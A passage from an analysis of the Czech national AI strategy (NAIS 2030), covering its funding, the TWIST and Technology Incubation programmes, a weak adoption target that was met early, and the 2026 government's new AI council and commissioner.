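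The Technology Agency was the largest funder, with more than CZK 4.5 billion. The education ministry provided about CZK 3.3 billion, but almost CZK 2.7 billion of that paid for research infrastructure. The Czech Science Foundation gave just over CZK 1 billion. The government concludes that public support is insufficient and that the country could quickly lose its research potential without stable, dedicated funding, but the strategy doesn't include a new budget.

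A much larger figure, CZK 19 billion, is often quoted for the strategy, but the strategy's funding chapter gives no such total. In the OECD database, *National AI Strategy of the Czech Republic 2030* puts spending at EUR 125.167 million a year. Over six years, at about CZK 25.3 to the euro (roughly the exchange rate when the government adopted the strategy), this comes to almost exactly CZK 19 billion, so the annual figure is probably the same estimate divided by six.

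It is unclear from the entry what the money covers. Since the strategy has no budget, the CZK 19 billion is presumably the total expected AI spending under existing programmes rather than new money. It averages nearly CZK 3.2 billion a year, compared with between CZK 1.6 billion and CZK 1.9 billion a year in the earlier analysis. Spending would roughly double if both figures covered the same kinds of project, but there is no way to check that.

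### Support for firms and start-ups

MPO's main new instrument is TWIST, a grant programme for applied research in strategic technologies, with a reported budget of CZK 5 billion for 2025 to 2031. It reflects the government's view that research money should lead to more practical results.

In July 2026, the ministry announced the results of the second call, which was for AI. According to ParlamentníListy.cz's *Ministr Havlíček*, applicants submitted 318 projects and asked for CZK 4.27 billion. The ministry will support the best 40 with CZK 630 million, an average of about CZK 16 million per project. Firms of any size could apply, alone or with universities and other firms, for up to CZK 30 million per project.

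Only one applicant in eight succeeded, but some of the rejected projects were surely weak, so the reserve list is a better measure of the shortage of money. MPO says it could still fund more than 30 projects, depending on the 2027 budget. At the same average grant, 30 would cost about CZK 470 million, so the programme could use nearly twice the money it had for this call without supporting projects that the ministry considers poor.

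TWIST partly fills a gap that the government identified in 2024, when the country had no programme specifically for AI research and innovation. It does little for basic research, and it isn't designed for a small manufacturer that only wants to know whether an existing AI tool would help. Such a firm can go to one of six European Digital Innovation Hubs, which offer training, advice and a chance to test technology before buying it. Four of the six specialise in AI.

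The state agency CzechInvest runs a separate programme for start-ups, Technology Incubation. The plan was to support up to 250 young companies in seven fields, including AI, with about CZK 850 million over five years. AI companies made up 103 of the 463 applicants in the first three calls. The AI Committee's agenda in December 2026 included a successor, Technology Incubation 2.0, and a new version of TREND, an older programme for industrial research.

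The annex to NAIS 2030 describes the market for the first large investment round as reasonably well supplied, but money is short later, when a company needs to expand abroad. Foreign investors provide most of the money for that expansion, and the government worries that promising Czech firms will be sold to foreign owners too early.

The measures in key area 6 include a fund that invests in other venture capital funds, help with exports, and representation for Czech AI start-ups in the United States and Canada. They address the right problem, which more grants for beginners would do little to solve. Some of a small country's best companies will inevitably leave, but the state can reasonably hope that their founders and engineers will invest some of the money they make at home.

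### A target that no longer tests anything

The AI Committee is supposed to check progress every year and approve a fuller report every two years that covers how much money the ministries have allocated and spent. Two years had passed by July 2026. In March that year, the OECD database still recorded that nobody had evaluated the strategy.

The strategy uses two kinds of indicator. Performance indicators track the projects in the Action Plan, so they can't work properly without a plan. Context indicators track the country as a whole, using official statistics and international rankings. They are available whatever happens to the plan, but they are much less useful for judging whether the strategy is working.

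The rankings are particularly weak tests. In the Oxford Insights index, Czechia came 31st in both 2019 and 2023 and stayed within two places of that rank in between. A country can also evidently do well in part of an index by having a good strategy document. In the 2023 Global AI Index, Czechia's best result was 17th place, for government strategy, and it came 41st for its private sector.

The only numerical target in the chapter on monitoring is for 16% of firms to use AI by 2030. The government took it from an earlier digitalisation plan. In 2023, 5.9% of Czech firms used AI, compared with 8% in the EU. Reaching 16% meant nearly tripling the Czech share in seven years, which was a reasonable ambition at the time.

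By November 2026 the share was 35%, according to Prague Daily News' *Nearly 75% of Large Firms in the Czech Republic Use AI* (2026). It had doubled in a year, so the 2025 figure was about 17% or 18%. If the surveys are comparable, Czech firms met the target five years early, and by 2026 the share was more than twice the target.

The strategy probably caused little of this change. Forty TWIST projects are too few to explain a change across thousands of companies, and a likelier cause is cheap generative AI tools that need no installation. Firms can also qualify as "using AI" quite easily. A factory that has rebuilt its quality control around machine vision may count the same as an office that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot.

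In March 2026, Kačena, the government's AI commissioner, implicitly rejected the target by describing Czech companies' adoption of AI as weak, although the most recent annual figure was already above 16%. If he was right, a country can meet the target while adoption is still weak.

A better target would focus on how small firms use AI, since nearly three-quarters of large firms already use it. One example is the share of small manufacturers that use AI in production, which would be harder to raise through chatbot subscriptions alone and closer to the aim of key area 6.

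### The new government

Andrej Babiš's coalition of ANO, SPD and the Motorists has kept NAIS 2030. In October 2026, MPO was still promoting the strategy's main directions at the engineering fair in Brno.

Much of the practical policy comes from Lukáš Kačena, who previously headed prg.ai, a Prague association that connects AI researchers, companies and public bodies. In March he said that Czechia had good technical education but too few ICT specialists, and that it wasn't using the potential of its start-ups. He wants the country to become the Central European centre of AI.

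His plans for companies are more specific than most typical measures:

- Small firms would get vouchers for pilot projects, modelled on Irish grants for exploring an idea and testing whether it is feasible.
- Start-ups would be able to offer employees shares under a workable system in 2026, and a start-up law would follow in 2027.
- Health care, including mental health, would get its own AI programme and a regulated space for sharing data.

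The vouchers look like the best value because they would reach firms too small for TWIST, and a failed pilot would cost the state little. The share scheme is also sensible, because young companies can rarely match the salaries that foreign technology firms pay AI engineers.

Kačena told the AI Committee in September that his plan for shared tools in public administration now includes locally run language models, according to Domácí Politika's *Kačena chce úřadům dát společné nástroje pro umělou inteligenci* (2026). The state IT company NAKIT has since advertised for a head of AI to move the technology from pilots into everyday use, as Brejlová reports in *Stát hledá šéfa pro AI*. The opposition party ODS also wants shared AI infrastructure for the state but disagrees about who should run it, preferring the Digital and Information Agency.

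At the same September meeting, the committee that oversees the strategy heard that the most advanced models make it easier to find and exploit security vulnerabilities, a risk that NAIS 2030 barely covers. The committee made a modest start by stressing continuous monitoring and international cooperation.

The biggest change in management is the Government Council for AI, which the cabinet created in November 2026. The prime minister chairs it, with the industry minister as first vice-chair and Kačena as executive vice-chair. It will coordinate the strategy and prepare major decisions for the cabinet, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* (2026). Its members include the ČVUT rector Michal Pěchouček, the language-model researcher Jan Hajič and the start-up founder Martin Rehák. Brejlová writes in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy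 jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák* that members can take proposals directly to ministers or the prime minister.

This could remedy the AI Committee's main weakness, because a prime minister can settle disputes that a senior MPO official can't, such as one between two ministries over who pays for AI Chairs. But MPO has to run the council within existing budget limits, and Czechia already has about twenty government councils. The AI Committee also continues to meet, so two bodies now coordinate the same strategy. The obvious division of work would be for the committee to track projects and the council to deal with those that are stuck.

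Lukáš Benzl, director of the Czech AI Association, welcomed the council but told the news agency ČTK that it made sense mainly if it connected the state with experts and business and helped turn the strategy into concrete steps. He warned against stopping at strategies and discussions. The industry minister, Karel Havlíček, said on the same day that the council's task was to link research with business and make the ministries work together. His statement addresses cooperation but not the concrete measures Benzl asked for. An approved Action Plan with a name and a sum of money beside each project would better meet that demand.
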